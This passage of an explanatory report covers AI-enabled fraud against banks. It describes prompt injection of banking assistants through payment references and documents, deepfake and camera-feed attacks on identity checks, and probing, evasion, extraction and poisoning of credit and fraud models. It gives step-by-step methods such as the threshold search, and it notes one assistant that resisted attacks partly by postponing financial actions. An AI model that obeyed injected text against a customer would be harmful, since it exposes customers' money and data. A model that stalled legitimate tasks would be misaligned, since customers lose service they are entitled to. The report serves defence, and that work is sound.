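| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 43.8% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.5-Flash | 28.5% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.6% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 18.1% |

GPT-4o's rate is higher here than in the 2025 study, but the figures aren't directly comparable because the two sets of attacks had different goals. The two strongest models resisted nearly every attack in the first column, but the results in the second column mean a bank could not safely assume its assistant was secure, especially if an outside company supplied some of the tools.

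*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) tested Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 20 pairs from the banking part, each combining a customer task with an attack. Without an added defence, no attack succeeded on either model. With spotlighting, a defence that marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, two of the 20 attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded. Zero successes in 20 attempts is weak evidence of safety, because a true success rate of 14% would still produce that result about one time in 20. Fable 5 completed none of the customers' tasks under attack, so an attacker could still have disrupted the service.

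Attacks can also have a success rate of zero because the assistant fails to act. *Render Before Reading* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted every AgentDojo attack under its default instructions, but often because it put off financial actions whose details were unclear. The researchers therefore told the model to act without asking for clarification, so that the test would measure resistance to injections.

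Most of these tests used fixed wording, which an attacker can improve. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fixed attacks had stopped working on the leading models by mid-2025. Their attack uses a group of AI agents that propose wordings, see how the target responds, share notes and try again. It could reliably make models, even those that had done well on public tests, follow instructions hidden in tool results. The injected instructions asked for harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so a model could not pass just by recognising a dangerous request. This matters in banking, where adding a payee is harmful only if the customer didn't ask for it. The team, from Google DeepMind, switched off the separate protections that normally surround its Gemini models, so the results apply to the models alone, not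 to finished products.

Repeating an attack until it works can be cheap. *SecPO* (2026) tested an automated attack that could make up to 800 attempts on each of 80 AgentDojo cases. It succeeded in 11.3% of the cases against GPT-5.5 and in 90% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Half of the successes against Gemini took 29 attempts or fewer and cost less than a dollar. A criminal could rehearse an attack on a bank by opening an account there, sending it small payments and asking the assistant about them.

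Attacks also work better when their aim resembles the customer's own request. In *IterInject* (2026), success rates averaged 53.7% in AgentDojo's banking tasks but only 11.1% in its office tasks, probably because the injected goals in banking look more like things a customer would ask for. Gong, Wang and colleagues tested this idea in *On Task, Off Track* (2026) with attacks that leave most of a correct answer intact and change one important detail. On language tasks such as answering questions, these attacks succeeded 36.7% of the time against a model trained to resist injections, compared with 3.2% for standard attacks. At a bank, such an attack might produce an invoice summary that is accurate except for the account number.

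### Better filters or a different design

Some developers try to detect malicious text more accurately, while others assume that some of it will always get through and limit what the model can do afterwards. They disagree mainly about how much a piece of text reveals about its purpose.

A bank can add a filter without rebuilding its assistant, and the filter will stop crude attacks. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of AI systems that screen job applications, recommends filters as an extra layer and as a source of evidence for human reviewers, but not as the control to rely on. Attackers can reword their text to avoid known patterns. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out that classifiers that learn from a fixed set of examples can miss new kinds of attack. Kodathala found that a content-safety filter flagged only four of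 eight attacks on AI agents, because the rest read like ordinary requests.

A filter can do better if it checks more than the text. *FinHarness* (2026) describes a system for financial agents that compares each proposed tool call with what the user asked for. In one test, the user wanted to read a note, and injected text led the agent to look for payees and their details. The system intervened because reading a note does not require financial account data. This check relies on another language model, though, which an attacker can also try to manipulate.

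An assistant that reads customers' emails illustrates the case for redesign. *MATRA* (2026) uses expert judgement, not measured success rates, to rate the risks of an attack in which a malicious customer uses an email to obtain other customers' records. The risk of injection stays high whatever the company does, because reading emails is the assistant's job. But every route for sending the records out is rated low-risk once the company limits whom the assistant can email and removes links that could carry data. The rule on links has to cover images too, because some apps load images automatically and an image's address can contain the stolen data.

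Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) measured a design of this kind in *Kairos*. Their program sits outside the agent and checks every file change and network request before it takes effect. Fixed rules settle the clear cases. The program holds back many of the doubtful ones while the agent keeps working, and a second model or a person decides once there is more evidence. On AgentDojo, this reduced attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. A stricter version, which refused everything the rules did not clearly allow, was no safer and completed only 42.7% of legitimate tasks.

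Other restrictions have similar drawbacks. In Sakib and colleagues' tests of three models on banking tasks, a tool filter stopped every attack, but the share of customer tasks the agents completed fell from 64.6% to 27.1%. Kodathala allowed payments only to known payees. This blocked all seven harmful tool calls that the two models attempted, but it also blocked a customer's legitimate payment to a new payee. Letting customers confirm new payees outside the chat would reduce the number of legitimate payments blocked.

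Controls on the assistant's actions would not have stopped the Bunq attack, because the harm came from the reply itself. Hempel and colleagues say their design does not cover this kind of harm. A bank can remove outside links from replies and block requests for passwords, but a false reply could still include a phone number for the customer to call. The bank can also withhold payment descriptions from the assistant, but the assistant needs them to answer a customer who asks what a payment was for.

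For assistants that can move money or change an account, the evidence favours fixed limits enforced outside the model, with filters as a supplement. Misleading replies are harder to prevent through system design, so filters and monitoring matter more against them.

### Traces of an indirect injection

A bank can look for traces of such an attack in the data it stores, the replies its assistant writes and the tools its assistant calls. Most of these traces can also have harmless causes.

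| Where to look | Possible sign of an injection | Possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Payment references, merchant names and emails | Text that addresses an assistant or claims to come from the bank | A payer asking for a receipt or a refund |
| Uploaded documents | Text that a human reader cannot see | A hidden text layer added by scanning software |
| Payee names and other short fields | Web-page code or fragments of it | A badly formatted export from accounting software |
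| Incoming payments | Several tiny transfers with strange references | Small deposits that verify an account |
| Assistant's replies | An unfamiliar link, a request for login details or a missing transaction | A merchant's real web address |
| Tool calls | A search or action that the question did not require | A model checking more records than it needed |

Instruction-like text is a weak sign of an attack on its own because invoices and payment references are full of real instructions. *ActGuard* (2026) describes a system for checking agents' actions and gives criteria for telling malicious instructions from legitimate ones. The system flags text that tries to override the agent's instructions, adds work the user's task does not need, sends private data to an unauthorised recipient or impersonates an authority. It does not flag steps that the task requires, or sensitive data that comes without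 an instruction. By these criteria, "pay by Friday" is harmless on an invoice the customer wants to pay, but a request on the same invoice for a list of the customer's other payees should be flagged.

Attackers may also disguise their text to get past filters. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists invisible characters and look-alike letters with different computer codes among the methods. A bank can check for both before the text reaches the model. It can also compare the text its software extracts from a PDF with what is visible on the page, which should expose white text on a white background.

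Unneeded tool calls are stronger evidence, provided the bank can compare them with the customer's question. For example, an assistant asked to show this month's transactions has no need to search the payee list and then send an email.

An assistant's reply sometimes reveals that an attack has succeeded. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) tested attacks designed to stay hidden from the user. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, 65% of those against GPT-4o-mini succeeded, but only 17% succeeded covertly, because the model often mentioned the injected action in its answer. With Qwen3-235B, 89% succeeded, and 44% did so covertly. A reply that confirms a payment the customer never requested should therefore count as a sign of an attack, and customers need an easy way to report such replies.

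Rehearsals may leave traces before any other customer is at risk. An account that receives dozens of one-cent payments with odd references, and whose owner asks the assistant about transactions after each one, looks much more suspicious than an account with a single small payment. A bank can find this pattern only if it links its payment records to its chat logs.

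## How do forged faces, voices and documents defeat automated checks?

Most identity checks use models that compare images and don't follow written instructions, so prompt injection is of little use against them. Attackers instead supply false evidence, such as a forged passport or a deepfake, a realistic AI-made imitation of a person's face or voice. In a November alert, the US Treasury's financial-crime agency, FinCEN (2024), reported that banks had been flagging more suspected deepfakes since 2023. Criminals had opened accounts with identities that AI had probably helped to forge, then used them to receive and launder money from other frauds. The alert relies on banks' suspicions, so some of these forgeries may have been ordinary edited images.

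### The steps of remote onboarding

An attacker can target each of the three checks that a remote applicant usually has to pass:

1. **Document capture.** Software reads the details in the photo of a passport or driving licence and looks for signs of forgery. An attacker can alter a genuine document, generate a false one or use a stolen one.
2. **Face match.** A model turns the document photo and a new selfie into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. An attacker can put their own photo on the document or make their face look like the victim's.
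3. **Liveness check.** An active check asks the applicant to do something that shows they are present, such as turn their head, while a passive check analyses the image without asking for any action. An attacker can use a mask, a photograph, a recording or a deepfake that moves in real time.

A thief with a stolen passport has a genuine document but the wrong face, so the face match and the liveness check have to stop the fraud. A fraudster who puts their own photo on a forged licence can pass both checks, because they are a live person who matches the picture. Only the document check or a comparison with outside records can expose that forgery, so a bank can't make up for a weak document check by buying a better liveness check.

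### Fakes shown to the camera and fakes fed into the stream

A presentation attack shows a fake to a real camera, whereas camera-feed injection replaces the camera's video with a false stream. Carta (2025) explains in *Injection attack* that attackers prefer injection for deepfakes because it avoids two problems with filming a screen: the picture quality drops, and the best liveness checks easily detect screens.

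Attackers can inject false video into an identity check by using a fake camera, such as a program that presents a video file as a webcam, or by replacing the images after a real camera captures them. The video may be a stolen recording, a live face swap or an entirely synthetic face.

| | Fake shown to the camera | Camera-feed injection |
|---|---|---|
| What the camera sees | A mask, printout or screen | Nothing that reaches the check |
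| Traces in the picture | Glare, flat surfaces, paper edges or screen patterns | Possibly none, or flaws in the deepfake |
| Traces in the session | Usually few, because the camera and phone are real | Virtual-camera software, an imitation phone or inconsistent device data |
| Main defence | Liveness detection | Protecting the camera and app from tampering, and checking session data |

A random instruction, such as "look left", stops a simple recording but may not stop a live face swap. FinCEN recommends live checks but warns that criminals can use tools that respond to such instructions. It adds that the responses may still contain inconsistencies.

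A liveness certificate may not cover injection attacks, because the main international standard for liveness testing covers attacks presented to the camera. A separate European specification, CEN/TS 18099, has covered injection only since November 2024. It was still the only such specification in use when the trade publication Biometric Update published *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. The same publication's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the testing laboratory iBeta began offering tests against the specification in 2026 and that an international standard is due in 2027. France's cybersecurity agency has run a certification scheme that includes injection tests since 2021.

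Carta edits the European specification and runs a laboratory that sells such tests, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. But the EU's cybersecurity agency shares his concern. Biometric Update's *EU cybersecurity agency outlines good practices for remote identity proofing* reports the agency's finding that deepfake presentation and injection attacks are the two biometric attacks considered hardest to mitigate.

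Criminals have used deepfakes against real identity checks. FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, a 2025 study by the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, describes a fraud in which fake news broadcasts promoted shares in a fraudulent company. The criminals collected the investors' money in a central account and moved it into cryptocurrency wallets, using deepfakes to pass the wallets' identity checks. FATF doesn't say how much was lost or whether the criminals injected the video.

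### How liveness checks and face matching perform in tests

The US Department of Homeland Security runs some of the most detailed independent tests of liveness systems. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers a recent round of 18 systems. Only one of the 12 passive systems met the minimum standard for stopping attacks, compared with three of the six active systems.

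The successful passive system, made by Paravision, accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. An active system from Idemia accepted 3.3% of attacks and rejected 4.8% of genuine users. Another active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, slightly more than the test allowed.

As with attacks on chatbots, repeated attempts make success more likely. If each attempt has a 1.7% chance of success, 40 independent attempts give about a 50% chance of at least one success. A bank therefore has good reason to limit retries and to link attempts from the same device.

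Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* describes an earlier round of liveness detection tests, with more than 1,200 attacks and 660 volunteers. The median error rate on screens and printouts was 2%, but one system got 88% of them wrong. Two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. The systems in the two rounds differed, so the results don't show that liveness detection got worse.

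Face matching did better. In the recent round, 10 of 16 systems met all the minimum standards, and five met stricter goals (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*). In the earlier round, most systems rejected more than 99.99% of random impostors, but impostors of the same demographic group as the victim succeeded ten times as often. A thief with many stolen documents can exploit this by choosing one that shows a similar-looking person.

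The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, set limits for identity services. A face matcher may wrongly match at most one impostor in 10,000 and wrongly reject at most one genuine person in 100. Attempts to impersonate someone by showing the camera a fake must succeed less than 7% of the time. The 2025 revision also added controls for injection and forged media.

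Performance in live use may be worse than these tests suggest. In the earlier Homeland Security round, error rates varied considerably between phones, and an attacker can choose whichever phone works best. Criminals can also use injection, which presentation tests don't cover. The tests did not include measurements of the same systems in live use, so they can't show the size of any drop.

FinCEN's alert reports that institutions often find AI-generated identity documents when they re-review account-opening files, sometimes because of suspicious activity on the account. Those documents had passed the first check, but FinCEN doesn't say how many forgeries that check stopped, so the alert can't provide a failure rate. FATF warns that new techniques can quickly make detection tools obsolete.

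### Identities made from real and invented details

A synthetic identity combines real and false personal details, such as a stolen identity number, an invented name and a new email address, to create a person who does not exist. FATF reports that criminals in one jurisdiction opened bank accounts and got past facial recognition using "hybrid" identities, which merge information from victims and suspects. One likely reason this worked is that the altered document showed the suspect's own face, so the face match would have been correct.

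This puts most of the burden on the document check, which performed poorly in the Homeland Security tests. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* describes a test of seven systems on genuine identity documents from Maryland and California and on forgeries supplied with help from a government laboratory. Only one system met the minimum standards for both accepting genuine documents and rejecting forged ones. Another rejected just 0.6% of genuine documents but accepted 13.8% of the forgeries. A third rejected more than 97% of genuine documents and still accepted over 10% of the forgeries.

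A bank can get stronger evidence by reading the chip in a modern passport, because the issuing state digitally signs the chip's data. However, according to the EU agency's report, private firms face legal obstacles to using this method.

Synthetic identities can also go undetected longer than stolen ones because there may be no victim to complain. NIST requires identity services to notify people after a successful check and tell them how to dispute it. A victim of identity theft who receives this notice can report the fraud, but the notice for a synthetic identity may go to an address the fraudster controls.

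### Cloned voices

Voice-authentication software turns a recording of the customer into a voiceprint, a set of numbers that describes the voice, and compares later calls with it. A cloned voice may reproduce the features that the software measures. Asking the caller to repeat a random phrase stops fraudsters from playing an old recording, but voice-cloning software that can generate any sentence can say the phrase too.

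The European injection specification also covers voice recognition. A bank's own app may be able to check that the sound came from the phone's microphone. On an ordinary phone call, the bank receives only the sound, so it has less evidence about how the caller produced it, and the rest of the session matters more. For example, an unfamiliar number and a request to change the registered phone should raise suspicion even when the voice matches.

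In the best-documented losses, a fake voice or face deceived a person rather than an automated check. *AI-Enabled Fraud Is On the Rise* (Jagtiani, Rau and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in the United Arab Emirates in which criminals imitated a senior executive's voice and persuaded a bank manager to approve a $35 million transfer. The manager had spoken to the real executive before, so the clone in effect passed an informal voice check. The case doesn't establish that the same recording would have fooled voice-authentication software.

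A video-call fraud in Hong Kong also caused a large loss, but sources disagree about its size. Jagtiani and colleagues put it at HK$25 million, or about $3.2 million. The CNN article they cite gives $25 million in its headline, so they may have confused the currencies. FATF describes a similar fraud with a loss of $25 million.

Qasim, in *Securing digital financial assets from AI-driven fraud, a shared mission*, adds that scammers imitate elderly or dead people to intercept inherited accounts. Recognising a familiar voice offers little protection in such cases. It is safer to call back on a number already on file, just as it is safer to use a contact on file for password resets.

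### Altered evidence in claims, refunds and loan files

Fraudsters can also edit the evidence a model uses to decide on a payment. A motorist could add a dent to a photograph of an undamaged car, or make a small scratch look like serious damage. A shopper could alter a picture of a product to claim a refund, and a loan applicant could change the salary on a payslip. A model may accurately estimate repair costs from a photograph without checking whether the damage is real.

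Payslips, repair invoices and photographs of cars can be harder to verify than identity documents. Passports have standard layouts and security features, but payslips and invoices vary between companies. An identity check also compares the document with a live face, and there is no equivalent comparison for a photograph of a car.

Comparing files from different customers can help expose forgeries that might look convincing on their own. In a case described by FATF, a financial institution noticed unusual amounts, volumes and timings in a company's payments and asked for photographs of the company's premises. Software found that the background of the shopfront and interior closely resembled a counterfeit document from another customer, whom the institution had already identified as high-risk. The institution concluded that the company was probably inventing its business activity.

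An insurer could apply the same method to damage photographs by looking for the same car, room or dent in earlier claims. It could also check each photograph's metadata, the information stored with the file, such as when it was taken and on what device. If a customer reports damage that happened on Tuesday but the photograph is dated the previous month, the insurer has reason to ask why. Missing metadata is weaker evidence because some messaging apps remove it, and matching metadata doesn't prove that a photograph is genuine because people can edit the metadata.

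Independent records are harder to forge than documents the customer submits. A lender can compare a payslip with salary payments into the applicant's account, and an insurer can ask a garage to inspect the car. Taking a new photograph through the insurer's app makes it harder to reuse an old one, although camera-feed injection could defeat that check too. Neither FinCEN nor FATF measures how well firms detect altered claims evidence.

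### Signals recommended by the authorities

The table combines FinCEN's 2024 red flags with two signals from FATF's study, the shared device and the reused background. The harmless explanations are examples of what an investigator should consider.

| Signal | Why it may indicate fraud | Possible harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party webcam software | It can replace live video with a prepared file | The customer uses it for work calls |
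| Repeated technical problems or a request to switch channels | The applicant may be avoiding a check that would expose the fake | An old phone or poor connection |
| Refusal to use multi-factor authentication | The applicant may not control a second device | The customer has no smartphone |
| A photo that looks edited or doesn't fit the stated age | Someone may have altered the photo or combined two people's details | An old or badly lit photo |
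| Documents that contradict each other | A forger may have assembled them from different sources | A recent change of name or address |
| A face found in an online gallery of AI-generated faces | The person in the photo may not exist | A mistaken match |
| An alert from deepfake or AI-text detection software | The file or answer may be synthetic | A photo filter or help with writing |
| Location or device data that conflicts with the documents | Someone elsewhere may be operating the account | Travel or a recent move |
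| One device used by several customers | One person may control all the accounts | A family sharing a tablet |
| The same background in different customers' pictures | One group may have produced all the evidence | Businesses sharing an office |
| Rapid payments from a new account, especially to gambling sites or cryptocurrency exchanges | The owner may be moving stolen money before the bank can stop it | A customer moving savings to invest |
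| Many rejected payments or chargebacks, which are payments reversed after a dispute | The account may be receiving money from fraud | A new shop with delivery problems |

FinCEN stresses that no single red flag proves fraud. Several together can be much stronger evidence, especially when they come from different parts of the process. Virtual-camera software is common, so it is weak evidence alone, but a harmless explanation is much less likely if the same device has also opened four accounts under different names.

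Rapid movement of money is a useful warning sign because it doesn't depend on the quality of the forgery. Even a criminal with a perfect deepfake wants to withdraw the proceeds before a victim complains, preferably by a route that makes recovery difficult. But the sign appears only after the account has opened, and a patient criminal can leave the account inactive for months. FATF also warns that criminals could use AI to study official guidance and avoid the behaviour it describes.

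Later official guidance has changed the list only slightly. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) lists the November 2024 alert as its only one on deepfakes that year. FATF's indicators closely follow FinCEN's and cite the alert, so they don't independently confirm that the signals work. In July 2026, FinCEN (2026) issued an alert about student-aid fraud, not deepfakes specifically. One of its red flags is several accounts opened online within a short time, each receiving a single student-aid refund (Orrick (2026)). That pattern would also fit a group opening accounts with false identities.

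One bank may see only part of a fraud pattern. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets US banks share information about suspected money laundering. Qasim, who examines banks' IT risks at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, describes banks using this provision to share signs of deepfakes and mass account takeovers.

### What the fallback costs honest customers

Every check also rejects some genuine applicants. At the rates measured in the test, Paravision's passive system would reject fewer than 50 out of 10,000, while Idemia's active system would reject about 480. The median active system in the earlier round failed to confirm 15% of genuine users, so 1,500 out of 10,000 would need to try again or verify their identity another way.

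Those errors were more common among older people, with active systems failing for 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of people aged 46 or over. A firm that treats repeated technical problems as a red flag is therefore more likely to wrongly flag older customers. NIST allows biometric systems to perform at most 25% worse for any demographic group than for the population as a whole, though its examples concern face matching, not liveness.

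Searching for reused faces can also flag honest applicants. NIST allows such a search to falsely match up to one person in 1,000, so a bank with 100,000 honest new applicants could wrongly link as many as 100 of them to somebody else. Some might be twins. NIST forbids identity services from rejecting anyone because of a match until a person has reviewed it.

The alternatives take longer. Idemia's active check averaged 23 seconds, but mailing a code to a customer can take days. A branch visit may be difficult for someone who is disabled or lives far away. NIST allows services to issue a code that lets applicants continue an unfinished online check in person, so they don't have to start again. NIST also requires a complaints process that is easy to find and use.

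Human reviewers need protection against the same forgeries as the software. NIST requires training in comparing faces and an annual assessment, with practice cases that include relatives and twins. Even a trained reviewer may see only the video that an attacker has injected, so the reviewer also needs the device data and a separate way to contact the customer.

Jagtiani and colleagues recommend delaying risky transactions to give people time to investigate. They suggest triggering a delay when models disagree, for example when a voice matches but the payment looks unusual. This works only if the models have different blind spots, which is more likely when they learn from different data. The paper cites a 20% fall in UK cases of customers being tricked into making payments in 2024, after banks had invested in detection and intervention, but it doesn't separate the effect of delays from other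 causes. Delays may also cause real losses for honest customers, such as someone whose house purchase depends on a payment that day.

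## How do fraudsters find and exploit the weak points of credit and fraud models?

Credit and fraud models score an application or payment based on its details, and the firm approves, refuses or reviews the case depending on which side of a threshold the score falls. Fraudsters can feed a model false data by forging evidence. They can also attack the model itself by finding its threshold (probing), tailoring cases to get past it (evasion), corrupting the data it learns from (poisoning), or copying it by collecting its answers (model extraction).

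| Attack | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| Probing | Whether each attempt succeeded | At least one field, over repeated attempts |
| Evasion | Which fields affect the score, and in which direction | Enough of those fields to cross the threshold |
| Extraction | The model's answers to many realistic inputs | Most fields, in hundreds of inputs |
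| Poisoning | Roughly how and when the firm retrains the model | Training records or their labels |

### Which fields a fraudster can change

Much of the research on evasion began with images, where an attacker can alter every pixel slightly. Financial records allow less freedom. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) describes three limits: some fields are fixed, others accept only certain values, and others depend on each other. A thief can choose the amount of a card payment but not the card's history. A loan's monthly instalment follows from its other terms:

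instalment = P × r(1 + r)ᵗ / ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1)

where P is the amount borrowed, r the monthly interest rate and t the number of months. A loan of €10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months costs €332 a month. If a record gives the instalment as €250, ordinary software can reject it before the model produces a score.

Experiments that ignore these limits can mislead. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used 284,807 real card payments from 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. With full access to a fraud model, they shifted every field by the same amount in whichever direction made the model more likely to err. The model then caught 56% of the frauds, down from 92%. But no thief could have set 28 of the 30 fields directly, because they were anonymous mixtures of the original data.

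Xitong Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured how much the limits matter. Their benchmark, also called *FraudBench*, is separate from Pai and Xian's simulated bank. They attacked the same neural networks in three ways and counted the valid records that changed the model's prediction. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Data | Attack ignores the limits | Attack keeps records valid | Attack also changes only fields a fraudster controls |
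|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS online payments | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov simulated card payments | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The attack in the first column failed against the loan model because nearly all the altered loans broke a rule such as the instalment formula. Once the attack followed the rules, it succeeded hundreds of times more often, so a lender that looked only at the first column might wrongly conclude that its model was safe. The online-payment model was much harder to fool when the attacker could change only the fields a fraudster controls, because most of the useful information was in other fields. A firm can therefore make evasion harder by relying more on fields that outsiders can't alter, such as its own records of past payments.

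These attacks used full knowledge of the model, and the researchers measured the limits on changes in statistical units rather than money. *CaFA* (2025) better approximates a fraudster's costs by also minimising how many fields the attack changes and by how much.

Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, restricted their attacks to six fields that an applicant might influence. These were income, debt-to-income ratio, the balance and utilisation of revolving credit such as credit cards, loan purpose and postcode. They used data on 396,030 Lending Club loans and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen repaid loan above a randomly chosen default, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The attacks lowered the AUC from about 0.90 to between 0.86 and 0.88. Without the restriction, attacks of the same strength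 lowered it to between 0.74 and 0.78.

Training the models on altered loans seemed to help a great deal. The neural network's AUC rose to at least 0.95 on attacked data, higher than its score on unaltered loans. This is suspicious, because the model may have learned to recognise marks that the attack left on the loans, which would not help against a fraudster who used another method. Niewzwaag and colleagues did find that the protection transferred poorly to attacks that corrupted fields at random. They got the most balanced results by training on several kinds of attack at once.

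*Boundary on the Table* (2025) describes an attack that uses only a model's decisions, so an attacker may not need to see inside the model. On a credit-card approval dataset, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against every model tested. A real applicant might need to submit a new application to get each decision, so the number of attempts an attack needs matters to a lender as well as its success rate.

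### Finding a hidden limit with ten payments

Suppose a bank automatically approves payments to new payees up to a hidden limit and holds larger ones for review. A fraudster knows only that the limit is between €0 and €1,024. Each test payment at the midpoint of the remaining range halves that range, because the bank either approves it or holds it. Since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten payments are enough to locate the limit to within one euro.

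If the limit is €700, the fraudster first sends €512, which the bank approves, and then €768, which it holds. The limit must lie between them, so the fraudster next sends €640, the midpoint. The remaining amounts are €704, €672, €688, €696, €700, €702 and €701.

Ten such payments from one account would look odd. If the fraudster spreads them over ten accounts, each account shows a single payment of an ordinary size, and a rule that examines one account at a time will miss the pattern. The bank can see it only by pooling activity by device, payee or timing. Successive payments in the pooled data differ by €256, €128, €64 and so on, halving each time, which honest customers are very unlikely to produce.

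The bank can also make the search harder. If it freezes an account whenever it holds a payment, this fraudster loses four accounts. Someone who can risk only two held payments must approach the limit more cautiously and may need up to 45 payments. The bank can also vary the limit at random by a few euros, so that similar payments near it are sometimes held and sometimes go through. However, this does little to stop a fraudster who settles for sending €650 each time.

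Real limits may depend on the score as well as the amount. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system that Amazon uses to decide which orders to investigate. It accepts an order if the estimated probability of fraud is below

1 − (v × d − c) / (v × (m + d) + f)

where v is the order's price, d the share of the price lost if the order is fraudulent, m the profit margin, c the cost of an investigation and f the cost of inconveniencing an honest customer. Suppose the margin is 10%, the loss 90%, an investigation $5 and the inconvenience $10. An order with a 15% probability of fraud then passes if it costs less than $270, while one with a 20% probability passes only below $130. A fraudster can get through by spending less or by making the order look safer.

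According to Butler and colleagues, fraudsters "poke" around fraud models for holes, and their orders tend to gather just below the decision threshold. The evidence comes from a company with real fraudsters among its customers, but the paper does not measure how many orders fit the pattern. It also covers only retail orders, so it can't show how often criminals probe banks.

When FraudFox updates, it gives more weight to confirmed cases near the decision boundary. Fraud losses fell after Amazon introduced it, but the system also changed how Amazon combined its risk scores, so the drop does not measure how much fraud came from probing.

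### Attacks that learn by trial and error

A fraudster who doesn't know which fields matter to a model can use software that learns from each success and failure. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides the fields of a card payment into three groups. The fraudster controls the first group, which includes the amount, and knows but can't change the second, which includes the card number. The fraudster doesn't know the third, which includes the card's past payments.

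Their program chooses values for the fields it controls, submits the payment and adjusts its next choice based on the result. It cannot practise first, because every attempt is a real payment and the thief may lose the card if one fails. Earlier attacks on BankSealer, a banking fraud detector, assumed that malware on the victim's device revealed past payments. The newer attack does not need that information, so more thieves could use it.

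The team used simulated payments to test the attack against two kinds of detector: a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a neural network, which passes the data through layers of simple calculations. The table shows the average share of fraudulent payments that went undetected.

| Detector and attacker's access | First 300 attempts | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
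| Random forest, thief controls every field | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Random forest, card and terminal histories unknown | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network, thief controls every field | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Neural network, card and terminal histories unknown | 80% | 93% | 97% |

The random forest caught 82% of ordinary frauds and the neural network caught 81%. A bank that compared only these figures would miss the neural network's weakness. The random forest already missed 18% of ordinary frauds, so the attack gained relatively little against it when the attacker could not access the histories.

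Even a successful attack can involve many failed payments. At an average success rate of 75%, 1,000 of the first 4,000 payments fail, and in this simulation the detector blocks the card each time. A bank that linked those failures could notice the attack long before it reached 4,000 attempts. The experiment also made the attacker's task easier in some ways. The detectors did not learn from the attack as it happened, and the data contained equal numbers of honest and fraudulent payments, whereas fraud is rare in practice.

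Lunghi and colleagues also point out that a fraudulent payment doesn't need to look normal to a person. Investigators see only the few payments that the system flags, so fooling the software is usually enough.

### Copying a model through its answers

A fraudster who has a copy of the model can practise on it without risking any cards or accounts. In the experiment by Fok and colleagues, 34 of the 36 altered payments that fooled one model also fooled another of a different type. But both models were trained on the same payments, and an outsider would struggle to obtain a bank's labelled fraud data.

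*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how to copy a model using a small number of realistic records and at most 1,000 of the model's answers. The program generates varied new records and searches between pairs that received different answers, much like the search for the payment limit. It then trains the copy on the results. The method assumes that the target model returns probabilities as well as decisions, and that the attacker knows what type of model it is.

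Copies of a model that predicted people's income from census data agreed with the original in 71% to 90% of cases. A copy with 71% agreement may be poor, because always giving the more common answer to a yes-or-no question can also produce fairly high agreement. None of the six datasets concerned credit.

Explanations can make a model easier to copy. A lender may tell applicants which fields counted most against them, or what they could change to get approval. Magara and colleagues found that a ranking of influential fields gave attackers no consistent advantage. The explanation method LIME also returns ranges of values for each field. These ranges did help attackers, but withholding them gave little protection because attackers could calculate similar ranges from their own data.

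An explanation such as "we would have approved you with £2,000 more income" reveals more, because it gives a point on the model's boundary. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, use such answers to copy models built from decision trees exactly:

1. The attacker submits a case from the middle of the range of possible inputs.
2. The service returns the smallest change that would alter the decision.
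3. The attacker divides the range at that point and repeats the process in each part.
4. When no change within a part would alter the decision, that part is complete.

The copy is exact, but it may take many queries. A model that divides each of three fields at ten points can have up to 11 × 11 × 11 = 1,331 regions. The attack also works only if the service finds the nearest change within whatever region the attacker specifies, and Magara and colleagues say few deployed services do this.

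Fraudsters can test a lender's model more easily through online eligibility checkers and instant quotes, which can give an answer without a full loan application. Submitting a thousand full applications would be slow and conspicuous. A lender can limit the number of checks by device as well as by name, and return a broad band instead of an exact probability. Withholding all explanations would be a poor solution because applicants still need a useful reason for a refusal.

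### Corrupting what a model learns

A fraud model learns from past cases labelled, for example, "fraud" or "honest". *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports that corrupting the training data reduced the share of fraudulent insurance claims a model caught from 88% to 47%. According to Zeng and colleagues, the attack changed only 5% of the labels.

An employee or intruder might be able to change labels directly. Claimants and others without that access have to use slower methods. For example, a group with enough money could repay many small loans on time so that the lender's model learns to trust applicants like them, then default on larger loans. Customers could also falsely dispute genuine payments, which the bank might then label as fraud.

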